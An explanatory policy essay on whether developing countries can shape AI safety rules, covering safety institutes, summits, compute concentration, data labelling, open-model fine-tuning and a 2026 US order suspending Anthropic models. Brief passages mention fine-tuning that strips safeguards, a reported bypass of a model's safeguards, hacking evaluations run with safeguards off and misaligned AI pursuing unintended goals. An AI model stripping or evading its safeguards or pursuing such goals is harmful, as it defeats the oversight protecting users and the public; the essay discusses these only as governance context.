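# Whether a Global South country can lead on AI safety, and what regional coalitions have achieved

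## What the question means and which bodies matter

Rules for artificial intelligence (AI) include national laws, technical standards, company promises, declarations that governments sign at summits, and United Nations resolutions. Many concern safety, the effort to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, and most come from a small part of the world. *AI Governance, Safety and Infrastructure* (Sengupta, 2026), a briefing for an Indian law school and the Global Network Initiative, cites research that traced nearly two-thirds of more than 470 AI governance documents to Europe, the United States and China. Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean had contributed very little.

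A developing country that wants more say on AI safety can set up its own body to test AI models, host the negotiations, or join a coalition, a group of states that negotiates with a common position. Whether any of this could make it a leading voice depends largely on how one defines "leading" and "AI safety."

### Who counts as the Global South

The Global South is a loose name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific. It has no official list of members. The closest thing is the membership of the Group of 77 and China (G77), the main negotiating bloc of developing countries at the UN, which includes two high-income economies, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. India, Kenya and Nigeria clearly belong to the Global South, but the answer to whether a Global South country can lead on AI safety depends on whether China, Singapore and the Emirates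 are counted.

If China belongs to the Global South, the question is mostly settled. Advanced chips and AI capability are concentrated in the United States and China, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026). China has issued two versions of an AI Safety Governance Framework and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, both of which Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2025) list among its contributions in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*. Twenty-nine countries, including Brazil, signed the agreement to found that organisation in July 2026, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). By early November it had 38 founding members, according to *我国正推动世界人工智能合作组织实体化运行进程，已有 38 国作为创始成员国加入* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. But China builds frontier models,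 the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so its success is little evidence of how a country that builds none would fare.

Whether to count Singapore as part of the Global South is a different sort of problem, because it is tiny and rich and does serious technical work. Its safety institute wrote a paper on how to test a whole AI system, as opposed to the model inside it. The paper appears in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), an account by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) of joint work among government testing bodies. Singapore also announced in February 2026 that it would host a second international scientific exchange on AI safety that year, according to *Minister Josephine Teo's Visit to India for India AI Impact Summit* (2026), a factsheet from its digital ministry (MDDI). If Singapore counts, a Global South country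 already supplies testing methods to others.

The Emirates and China have both published frameworks for frontier risks. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, a commentary from a security policy centre in Geneva, mentions both. The Emirates can also afford compute, the chips and data centres used to train, run and test AI models, on a scale that few developing countries could match. Counting the Emirates as part of the Global South shows what a wealthy state outside the West can do, which is not quite what most people asking the question want to know.

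The record is thinner if all three are excluded. Lele and Pradhan (2026) note in *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit* that India was the first Global South country to host a summit in the main AI series. Kenya belongs to the group of governments that work together on testing advanced models. Sengupta calls it "one of the first" Global South countries in that group, but it is the only one if Singapore is not counted.

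### Two meanings of AI safety

In the narrow sense, AI safety means preventing severe harm from the most capable models, whether through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. An example would be a model that gives competent help to someone making a biological weapon. The broad sense also includes bias, harm to workers, false information and environmental damage. An example might be a language model that repeats caste prejudice when an Indian employer uses it to sort job applications.

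Sengupta associates the broad reading with many civil society groups, digital rights advocates and Global South governments, who want rules for harms that people can already observe. According to *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025), many in low- and middle-income countries also treat AI governance as one part of a larger agenda of using AI for development. A government could influence rules on bias or labour but have no influence over how anyone tests a frontier model for dangerous abilities. Claims of leadership often conflate these two kinds of influence.

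The two overlap, and the overlap may be where developing countries have most to offer. If a model refuses a dangerous request in English but not in Swahili, that is a safety failure in the narrow sense, and finding it takes people who speak Swahili.

### Four tests of a leading voice

The term "leading voice" is vague enough that any conference host can claim it. Four narrower tests are easier to apply: whether a country sets agendas, gets its wording adopted, supplies methods that others use, and changes what states or companies do. The United Kingdom after its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 is a good trial case because it is not one of the two AI powers, though it is rich and has many experts.

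Britain set the international agenda at first but then lost control of it. Talks at the G7, the G20 and the UN had already produced general principles for AI. *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024) describes how Britain turned governments' attention specifically to the risks of frontier models. Other countries hosted the later summits and widened the subject. Seoul added innovation and inclusivity in May 2024, and the Paris and New Delhi meetings no longer had "safety" in their titles.

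The wording test concerns norms, which are shared expectations about how states or companies should behave, whether or not they are legally binding. The European Union and more than two dozen countries, including India, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which expressed a shared concern about frontier AI. The Seoul Declaration of May 2024 then endorsed safety institutes, an idea that came out of the Bletchley process.

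Britain's strongest result was on methods. It founded the first publicly funded AI safety institute, and the United States, Japan, Singapore, Canada and the EU soon had their own. Mohanty and Bharadwaj say people were calling this imitation the "Bletchley effect". The institutional model spread first, and shared testing techniques followed more slowly.

Conduct is the hardest of the four tests. Before the summit, companies briefed officials on the risks of their models. At Bletchley, the companies present committed to independent testing of their latest models, and by June 2024 the British institute had tested five. This was a real change in behaviour, but the institute had no regulatory powers, and a company could have broken its promise without breaking the law. Even Britain, a rich country that met the other three tests, had to rely on the companies' goodwill.

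### What the safety institutes do, and the network that joins them

An AI safety institute is a public body that tests AI models and studies their risks, usually without power to regulate. The American institute sits inside the national standards agency, while Singapore gave the job to an existing university centre. The EU's AI Office does the work of an institute but, unusually, can also use legal powers under the EU's AI Act.

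Testing a model takes judgment. Evaluators first decide what they want to find out and choose relevant benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. They then fix the model's settings and the rules for scoring its answers, because two teams using different settings can get different results from the same model. They also have to draw out what the model can do, a step called capability elicitation. Without it, a test may wrongly record a dangerous ability as absent. In July 2026, AISI announced the first best-practice guide from the institutes' joint network. The guide covers all of these steps and is meant to help independent evaluators.

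That network began as a statement of intent at the Seoul summit in May 2024, signed by the EU and ten countries: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. When the International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched that November, Germany and Italy were not separate members, and Kenya, which had not signed in Seoul, had joined. Before the launch, Mohanty and Bharadwaj described the network's purpose as developing best practices, sharing resources for testing, exchanging findings and working together to monitor particular harms and incidents.

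In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to a new focus that reflected "long-term priorities and pace of AI development". That reason explains why the members added "measurement" but not why they dropped "safety".

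Britain had renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*, present the Network's renaming as part of the same trend. Paulo Carvao (2025) argued in an opinion piece that the American renaming marked a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competitiveness. NIST, the US centre's parent agency, says it wants the Network to pursue technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence" (*International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, 2026). Dropping "safety" from the Network's name probably made it easier for the US to stay. This is an inference from the order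 of events, and none of the governments concerned gave it as the reason in these announcements.

NIST in February 2026 and AISI in July listed the same ten members of the Network: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. India is not a member, although it announced its own safety institute in January 2025, and neither is China. A Global South government that wants to shape the Network's methods from inside therefore has at most two likely allies among the members, Kenya and, if it counts as Global South, Singapore.

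### The summits and the UN bodies

The AI summit series began at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and continued in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. Each host chooses the theme, and the declarations do not bind the countries that sign them.

The General Assembly created two newer UN bodies in 2025 through resolution 79/325. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is meant to give governments evidence-based guidance, and the Secretary-General nominated 40 experts from every region to it in February 2026. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments and others on subjects including safe development and the gaps in developing countries' AI capacity. It launched in September 2025 despite American opposition, which CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes, and first met in Geneva in July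 2026.

### Seven countries in everything, 118 in nothing

The case for those UN bodies relied on two figures that people still quote. Only seven of the UN's 193 member states took part in all seven major AI governance initiatives, and 118 took part in none. IISD, a sustainable development think tank, quotes the figures from a UN press release. *Governing AI for Humanity*, the September 2024 final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, is the original source. The Secretary-General had convened this group of experts in October 2023, and its report also recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue.

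The seven countries are the G7 members: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The seven initiatives are the OECD and G20 AI principles, both from 2019; the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention; the Global Partnership on AI's 2022 ministerial declaration; a 2023 G7 ministers' statement; the Bletchley Declaration; and the Seoul ministerial statement. The absences are spread very unevenly across the UN's regional groups.

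| UN regional group | Members | In none of the seven | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 48 | 89% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 | 81% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 76% |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 | 4% |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 | 0% |

The seven is close to meaningless because one of the initiatives was a statement by G7 ministers, so no country outside the G7 could have taken part in all seven. The 118 is more informative, but it also depends on which initiatives were sampled. The Advisory Body left out regional agreements, and it did not count a country as taking part merely because it belonged to the European Union or the African Union. It also left out the UN's own texts: two General Assembly resolutions from 2024 and UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which 193 states adopted. Including the UNESCO text alone would reduce the 118 to almost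 zero.

The count covers seven non-UN bodies, several of which have a fixed membership or are invitation-only summits. It shows fairly well which countries took part between 2019 and mid-2024. Of the 75 countries that had joined at least one, 44 had joined only one or two. But the count doesn't measure influence, since a government can sign a text it had no part in writing. The New Delhi Declaration of February 2026 has the backing of 92 countries and international organisations. Including it would almost certainly reduce the number of countries that had joined none, which stood at 118, but it still wouldn't show who chose the wording.

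## The case that developing countries can shape AI safety rules

A country that signed none of those seven initiatives may still matter to AI safety because of what companies and workers do on its territory. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, make this case in detail. All three worked with the ILINA Program, a Nairobi research group. They use the narrow meaning of safety and worry about a future AI system that outperforms the best humans at advanced tasks, makes and carries out its own plans, and pursues goals at odds with human values. Most research on preventing such a system focuses on the United States, China and Europe, but they argue that countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil could also affect the outcome.

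The argument is that a country's own rules gain global importance if companies train advanced models in its data centres, if its workers supply the human feedback that training needs, or if its developers modify powerful, openly released models. It also relies on developing countries having shaped international rules before. But affecting AI safety is a lower bar than leading on it, since a country also affects it if someone trains a dangerous model there unnoticed.

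### Hosting the computers

Training an advanced model takes a large cluster of specialised chips. Abungu and colleagues described two ways a developing country might come to host one. The first is that its government might build the cluster. India had already built 18 supercomputers under a national programme, and the best ranked 75th in the world in 2023. The second is that an AI company might rent space in a commercial data centre there. Training involves little interaction with users, so the data centre can be far from them, and poorer countries tend to offer cheaper land and generous tax breaks. The researchers used an estimate that a site needed at least 10 megawatts (MW) of power to train the most capable models, and they believed many data centres in developing countries had that much.

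That threshold is now far too low. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the biggest site it tracks, New Carlisle in Indiana, at about 1,037 MW, roughly a hundred times the threshold. The three largest operating sites on its list and the five largest planned ones are all in the United States. India is building on a smaller scale. The Pioneer's *RIL, Meta partner to develop 168 MW AI enabled data centre* (2026) reports that Reliance Industries will build a data centre in Gujarat within two years and lease capacity to Meta. At 168 MW, it would have about a sixth of New Carlisle's present capacity.

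After the US moved to restrict sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, trained more of their AI models in data centres in Southeast Asia, according to The Irish Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). They typically leased capacity from non-Chinese owners, which US rules then allowed. Host governments therefore had a chance to attach safety conditions to the training of some of the world's leading models.

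Abungu and colleagues had suggested what those conditions might be. Governments could make companies report large training runs, heavily penalise those that failed to do so, and inspect data centres at random. They could require private owners of supercomputers to check who their customers were. They could also require anyone training a model on a state-owned machine to pause if the model showed both significant capabilities and signs of misalignment, meaning it pursued goals its developers did not intend.

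Malaysia did begin to tighten its data-centre rules, but its actions concerned American export controls and had little to do with whether AI models were safe. In March 2025 its trade minister said he had formed a task force on the rules, and that US officials wanted servers with Nvidia chips to reach their intended destinations (Fortune, 2025). By June the government was checking press reports that Chinese engineers had flown in with hard drives full of data for building AI models, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025).

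In November 2026 the US government introduced a rule, described in Garcia Herrero's *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (2026), that requires a US licence for advanced AI chips shipped to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. A data centre anywhere in the world also needs a licence to serve companies with headquarters in China. Malaysia had a lot at stake because it had attracted RM123.5 billion of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of the year, according to Mustaffa's *Sudden chill amid a boom* (2026). Its government told data centres to comply, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

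The rule undercuts the 2023 argument's assumption that the United States was unlikely to cut off countries like India from the most powerful chips. The five countries do not include India, but they do include Singapore and Brazil, the other two countries that Abungu and colleagues name as potentially influential. A licence requirement is milder than a ban, but the country that controlled the chips still set the terms, and the host government passed them on.

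### Supplying the human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of making a language model more helpful and less harmful. The model writes several answers to a prompt and people choose the best one. A second model learns to predict those choices. Developers then train the first model to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

Much data labelling is done in low-wage countries. Sama, a San Francisco firm with workers in Kenya, Uganda and India, labelled data for OpenAI and reportedly paid Kenyan labellers about $13 to $16 a day. Abungu and colleagues argue that governments in such countries have power over a step that AI companies can't easily skip.

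They propose two ways to use it. Governments could strengthen labour rules, for example by raising the minimum wage for labelling and requiring contractors to provide more psychological support. They could also raise taxes on the contractors. Both measures would make RLHF more expensive, which the authors expect to raise the barrier to building highly capable AI. A poor country might not want to tax an industry that employs its people, so the authors suggest that lenders and aid donors could reward it for doing so.

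The paper notes that the leading companies may be rich enough to absorb the cost, in which case the proposals "may appear anodyne at best". Rough arithmetic suggests this concern is justified. A thousand labellers earning $15 a day for 250 days a year cost $3.75 million. Doubling their pay would add the same amount again, about a thousandth of the $4 billion that Amazon said in 2023 it might invest in Anthropic.

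A tax could also backfire. Contractors could move the work to a country without one, unless the main labelling countries acted together. Worse, a company facing a higher price for feedback might buy less of it, and RLHF is one of the steps that make models safer. The authors assume that companies would pay because they would not want to release badly misaligned models. This may be true of the biggest companies, but they would hardly notice the price. The labellers' welfare is a better justification for the labour rules, and one that doesn't depend on any effect on AI development.

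It was unclear even in 2023 how much RLHF depended on developing countries. OpenAI found the 40 labellers for one important study through Upwork and Scale AI, which recruit around the world, while Anthropic used US-based workers for one of its own. Since then, companies have made more use of feedback from other AI models, and they train models on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. Abungu and colleagues predicted the growth of AI feedback but expected people to keep a major role. People still do some of the work, but AI companies say little about whom they hire, so it is hard to know how much of it happens in Kenya or India in 2026. If the remaining work needs more expertise, richer countries may well get a larger share, since Abungu and colleagues cite one researcher who thought the more sophisticated tasks already went there.

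### Modifying open models

Some companies publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can download and change the model. One way to change it is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning can adapt a model to answer medical questions in Hindi, but it can also remove the model's safeguards.

Fine-tuning was already cheap in 2023. A technique called QLoRA had cut the memory needed to fine-tune a model with 65 billion weights from more than 780 gigabytes to about 48, which fits on a single chip. Many people in developing countries have the skills to do it. According to Stanford University figures cited by Abungu and colleagues, developers in India contributed 24.2% of the AI projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, compared with 14% for the United States.

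It was less obvious that fine-tuning could produce anything dangerous. One team made the chatbot Vicuna by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA model on 70,000 of users' conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answers at 92% of ChatGPT's quality, but more targeted tests showed that such imitations had picked up ChatGPT's confident style without most of its knowledge. Abungu and colleagues thought a better starting model and richer data could close the gap, and expected the danger to come when companies openly released much more capable models.

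The open models that developers can build on have become much stronger, and the leading ones now come mostly from Chinese companies. Meta was the paper's main example of a company committed to open release. The Irish Times reported that by late 2025 Alibaba's Qwen models were among the best in the world and developers outside China had widely adopted them. Of the three technical premises, the availability of strong open models has held up best. It also depends less on where data centres are, because a developer in Lagos can download the same weights as one in London.

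The paper proposes that developers who fine-tune the most advanced models assess the risks and report any problems to a government agency. The most capable fine-tuned models would need built-in monitoring and a controlled release, and developers would need official approval if the risk was severe or very uncertain. The paper acknowledges that this would take efficient and well-funded agencies, which most developing countries have lacked. It argues that India and Singapore run such agencies when a goal matters enough to them, citing tax compliance as an example. But a programmer who fine-tunes a downloaded model on one rented chip leaves much less of a trail than a taxpayer, whose employer and bank can tell the tax office where money has gone.

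### A record of changing international rules

The last premise relies on precedent. At the Paris climate talks in 2015, India argued that rich countries should make the deepest emissions cuts because they had caused most of the problem and could best afford to act. Under the resulting agreement, developed countries should take the lead with absolute, economy-wide targets for reducing emissions. Abungu and colleagues also cite the Non-Aligned Movement's part in reviews of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and the campaign for access to patented medicines.

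The paper calls these analogies, and they work only if developing countries have similar bargaining power over AI. India was the world's third-largest carbon emitter in 2015, so a climate agreement without it would have been much less useful. Few developing countries have comparable power over frontier AI. An AI treaty without India would lose legitimacy, but it could still cover almost all of the largest training sites. The nuclear example is weaker still, since the recognised nuclear powers kept their weapons.

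Developing countries could also use their bargaining power to weaken the rules. Abungu and colleagues worry that governments will come to see highly capable AI as essential to their development. They might then support weaker international rules, relax their enforcement of privacy law to attract AI companies, and tolerate poor conditions for data labellers. To prevent this, the authors want rich countries to include developing ones in the talks early, and they suggest conferences to train officials on the risks.

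### The weakest link

Abungu and colleagues open their paper by quoting Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, who wrote in 2023 that a single badly governed country, company or technology could undermine AI governance everywhere. If every country but one bans a dangerous activity, people who want to do it can go to the remaining country, and everyone else may suffer the consequences.

*The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, which Adan posted shortly before the Bletchley summit, gives the example of biological design tools, AI programs that help scientists design molecules such as proteins. These tools need comparatively little compute. If one country fails to stop someone from publishing a tool that is useful for making biological weapons, people everywhere can get it.

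The argument is strong when a dangerous capability is cheap to build or copy and the harm crosses borders, as with design tools and open models. It is much weaker for the largest training runs, because very few places can host them. Epoch AI's separate data on computing capacity show the gap growing at the top, with the record for the largest site doubling every seven months since August 2024. The argument also has little force for harms that stay within one country. If a Kenyan employer screens applicants with biased software, the harm is not due to a failure of Brazil's rules.

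C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, used trade and government records to trace three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips are probably smuggled to users in China. It found that buyers exploit gaps in coordination and enforcement between jurisdictions. A single country with lax enforcement can therefore weaken chip controls, even if it could never train a frontier model itself.

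Advocates usually conclude that countries that are weak links should help write the rules. Encode Justice (2025), a youth advocacy group, argues that including the Global South would stop companies from exploiting differences between countries' rules and make agreements more legitimate. Adan adds that governments are more likely to stay committed to rules they helped to write. She points to an investment agreement and an anti-counterfeiting agreement that seem to have faltered partly because the major economies behind them had excluded other countries. Excluded countries might also turn to a rival group, such as one led by China.

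Adan also presents the case for starting with a small group of similar countries. They can agree faster, they host most of the companies that create the risk, and others may copy their rules later, as many did with the European Union's data protection law. Her main counterargument is that AI capabilities spread, so any exclusive arrangement will eventually need more members. This argument is convincing for open models but less so for giant data centres.

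However, being a weak link does not guarantee a country any say in the rules, because powerful states can force it to comply instead of consulting it. When Chinese companies used Southeast Asian data centres to get around American restrictions, the United States changed the conditions for buying chips. Malaysia mattered enough to be a target of the new rule, but it did not help to write the rule.

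### Too few people, and national law as a fallback

Some supporters argue, more practically, that so few people work on AI policy in developing countries that each additional one could make a large difference. Abungu and colleagues offer some evidence of this neglect. When Open Philanthropy, then by far the leading funder in the field, advertised AI governance jobs in 2023, it preferred specialists in American, European, British or Chinese policy.

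A shortage of advisers makes it easier to find work as one, but the value of that work depends on the country. An adviser who helps Malaysia write rules for its data centres could affect models that people use across the world. The same adviser in a country with no large data centres and few AI developers would have less influence over frontier models, though perhaps just as much over how the local police use AI. The argument is therefore strongest for the handful of countries where one of the technical premises holds.

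Another argument for national law is that governments may weaken or abandon international rules. A country with its own law would still have some protection, including against officials who misuse AI. For example, a law that limits police use of facial recognition for surveillance can work without any treaty.

Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) question how much such laws can do. In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, written for the Canadian think tank CIGI, they warn that purely domestic measures "may have limited usefulness". People can reach a blocked foreign model through a virtual private network, which disguises where they are connecting from, and the data centre that runs the model may be outside the country's jurisdiction. They exclude China and Singapore from the Global South and describe six dangers for the remaining countries: economic decline,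 deadlier wars, lasting authoritarian rule, mass manipulation, the erosion of local cultures, and catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. As far as they knew, no regulator in the Global South had yet investigated the use of AI in its own society.

National law works best against harms that depend on somebody inside the country, such as an employer, a bank or a ministry. It can do little about the capabilities of a model running abroad. It also works poorly against the state if the state controls the courts, and the paper describes corruption and undue influence as recurring problems in many developing countries. The paper recommends acting while companies are still developing highly capable AI. Governments could appoint experts to study it specifically, write national and regional policies on its risks, and form coalitions to press Western governments and the leading companies.

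The more recent *AI and the Global South* (2026), published by the South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank for developing countries, calls for proactive domestic rules that include safeguards and promote innovation. It favours flexible frameworks that fit each country's needs, with particular attention to jobs and industrial development. A developing country can set an example on safety in this broad sense without a giant data centre or a frontier model, but it needs a regulator that enforces the rules, so that other governments have results to learn from as well as a text to copy.

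## The case that influence follows compute and expertise

A regulator who wants to limit what AI models can do has to know what they can do, and for the most capable models very few people are in a position to find out. Sceptics start from this problem. They don't usually claim that developing countries have nothing to contribute. Their claim is that the countries with the chips, the specialists and the companies will write the rules for frontier models, and everyone else will live with them. The argument runs roughly as follows:

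1. Safety norms for frontier models depend on tests. A government that wants to delay models with some dangerous ability has to define the ability and measure it.
2. Good tests take access to the model, computing power to run it, and specialists who can tell a real danger from a badly designed experiment.
3. Companies decide who gets access, and their home governments can overrule them.
4. A country without these things therefore ends up using definitions, thresholds and methods that others chose.

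Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, describe much the same mechanism, though they want to change it. In their account, economic power and power over governance reinforce each other. The countries that attract the most AI investment host the leading companies, whose models become the default everywhere else. Experts from the same few countries then dominate the discussion of technical standards and ethical principles.

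The claim that norms depend on tests is well supported for AI safety in the narrow sense, though rules on lending or hiring software don't require tests of frontier models. In December 2026 AISI, the British institute, reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. It said the result supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating of the models' hacking ability. A public body that can confirm or dispute such a rating has a kind of influence that a country doesn't gain by signing a declaration.

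### Who has the chips

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for every other country, including all of Europe, Japan and the Gulf states. Epoch AI also calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A data centre in Mumbai may well belong to one of these companies, so the 18% overstates what other countries' governments and companies control.

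India's public AI programme, the IndiaAI Mission, has a budget of ₹10,371.92 crore, according to TechRepublic's *India's Sovereign AI Push Runs Into US Model Access Limits*, which was worth about $1.25 billion when the government approved it in March 2024. By February 2026 the programme offered more than 38,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, at ₹65 an hour, according to PIB, the Indian government's press office. The total has since reportedly risen to 62,000. Stanford HAI (2026), the university's AI institute, puts the world's AI computing capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. Even if all 62,000 of India's GPUs matched an H100, they would make up less than 0.4% of that capacity.

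India's ₹65 hourly rate matches the government's May 2025 tender prices for some entry-level chips, but an H100 cost ₹153 an hour on demand, according to a comparison by the website veda.ng. The site also cites an Economic Times report that providers had committed 33,099 GPUs to the programme but end users were using only 7,418 of them, or 22%. By August 2026 the government had approved 237 projects and about 9.3 million hours of GPU time, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026), which would keep 38,000 chips busy for about ten days. If chips are sitting idle, India partly lacks teams that are ready to use them, or officials who can allocate them quickly.

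Other developing countries have further to go. In 2024, Brazil's government announced a plan to spend about R$23 billion on AI over four years, partly on a supercomputer. In much of Africa, the first obstacle is internet access. Okolo and Raji cite UN figures that 37% of Africans use the internet, compared with 67% of people worldwide, and they point out that poor connections hamper everything from collecting local data to running a finished model.

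These shares are a better guide to who can build a frontier model than to who can test one. A closed model is available only through its company's servers, so testers pay to send it prompts and the company supplies the chips. Specialists are therefore likely to be scarcer than chips for this kind of testing.

### Who has the specialists

Okolo and Raji cite a 2023 estimate that 42% of top-tier AI research talent moves abroad. The estimate covers the whole world, so a French researcher who takes a job in London counts as much as a Nigerian who leaves for California, and it can't show how much any one developing country loses. They say researchers leave because large companies in rich countries offer better pay and equipment, and because many universities in developing countries lack the specialised teachers and computing resources that advanced courses need. They also see some movement the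 other way, and one study lists Bangalore, São Paulo, Johannesburg and Lagos among emerging AI hubs.

Public institutes have to compete with the same companies for staff, and rich countries started with a good deal of money. Britain gave £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became AISI. Canada promised its institute C$50 million over five years in 2024. Even a rich country needs time to set up an institute. Australia's was still "being established" in May 2026, when its government signed an agreement with Britain to share expertise on AI capabilities and how to test for them. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) describes the agreement as part of its work with "trusted international partners". A country with such partners can start late and still learn from the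 most experienced institute.

### What a ten-language test would cost

Suppose a health ministry wants to know whether a popular chatbot gives harmful answers in ten languages. Its team writes 1,000 prompts in English and translates them into the nine other languages. A chatbot's answers to the same prompt can vary, so the team runs each prompt five times, producing 50,000 answers. Two speakers of the language each spend two minutes reading each answer, and a third settles the 10% of cases where they disagree. The prices below are assumed round numbers. Companies charge by the token, which is a word fragment.

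| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model | 2,000 tokens an answer, $50 per million tokens | $5,000 |
| Translation | 9,000 prompts of 50 words, 12 cents a word | $54,000 |
| First two graders | 3,333 hours at $20 | $66,700 |
| Third grader | 167 hours at $20 | $3,300 |
| Design and analysis | Three people for three months | $60,000 |
| Total | | $189,000 |

Almost all of the money goes to people, so doubling the cost of running the model would raise the total by less than 3%. Using another AI model as the grader would save more, but that model may be least reliable in the languages that prompted the test, so the ministry would still need speakers of Yoruba or Tamil to check its grading. Graders with medical training would cost more than $20 an hour in some countries and less in others.

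*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, Oxford, 2025) projected that the leading frontier training run of 2026 would cost about $1.1 billion. That is nearly 6,000 times the price of the ten-language test and would use up most of the budget of India's AI programme. So the sceptic is right that most countries can't afford to build frontier models, but many of them could afford to test one.

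AISI's December test is further evidence for this. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra against the simulated network cost $168, so a hundred runs at that price would cost less than $17,000. But someone first had to build a hardened company network with no deliberately planted way in. This is difficult enough that AISI itself made a setup error, which gave the models extra starting access. The models also ran with their safeguards off, which an ordinary customer can't arrange.

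There are several other things that the ministry's $189,000 doesn't buy:

- access before release, when a bad result might still delay the launch
- a version without safeguards, which shows what the model could do for someone who got round them
- the company's records of how it trained the model and what its own tests found
- notice when the company changes the model, after which the results may no longer apply
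- any obligation on the company to fix what the testers find.

Companies grant most of these by agreement, and only to a few governments. AISI has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others to evaluate their models, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*. Before Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it worked for weeks with the US government, AISI and several private organisations to attack the model's safeguards. The US and UK were the only governments Anthropic named.

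### The June 2026 shutdown

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the US, from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, a related model with fewer safeguards and strong hacking abilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the order covered its own foreign employees and that the company had to switch off both models for all customers to comply. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

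The letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and that the weakness exposed nothing other public models couldn't find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down.

Two weeks later the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", Fortune (2026) reported, citing a letter seen by Bloomberg. The partners were all American, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic's commitments in return included cooperating with the government on protocols for future models and reporting malicious activity to it, according to Sobhan's *US lifts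 restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). The department kept the right to reimpose the restrictions.

European bodies gained access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and lost it within days. Anthropic had offered the model to the EU's cybersecurity agency and NATO on 2 June through Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use the company's strongest models to find and fix flaws in their own software. In *Access is Not Safety*, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey describe the capability as "revocable at that government's discretion", referring to the US government.

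India was in a weaker position. Anthropic had let a few Indian organisations use an earlier model, Mythos Preview, when it expanded the programme, Free Press Journal reported. But in early July the government was still asking for Mythos 5, according to *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (Gupta, 2026). The top official at India's IT ministry said it had begun testing critical code with other models that were 60–70% as capable. Gupta writes that Washington had kept its restrictions on Mythos 5, whereas Anthropic had announced that they had ended. Both accounts may describe the same situation, because the end of the legal ban allowed Anthropic to admit more foreign partners but didn't oblige it to. Chatham House wrote on 2 July that the company was still working out with the US government whom to add.

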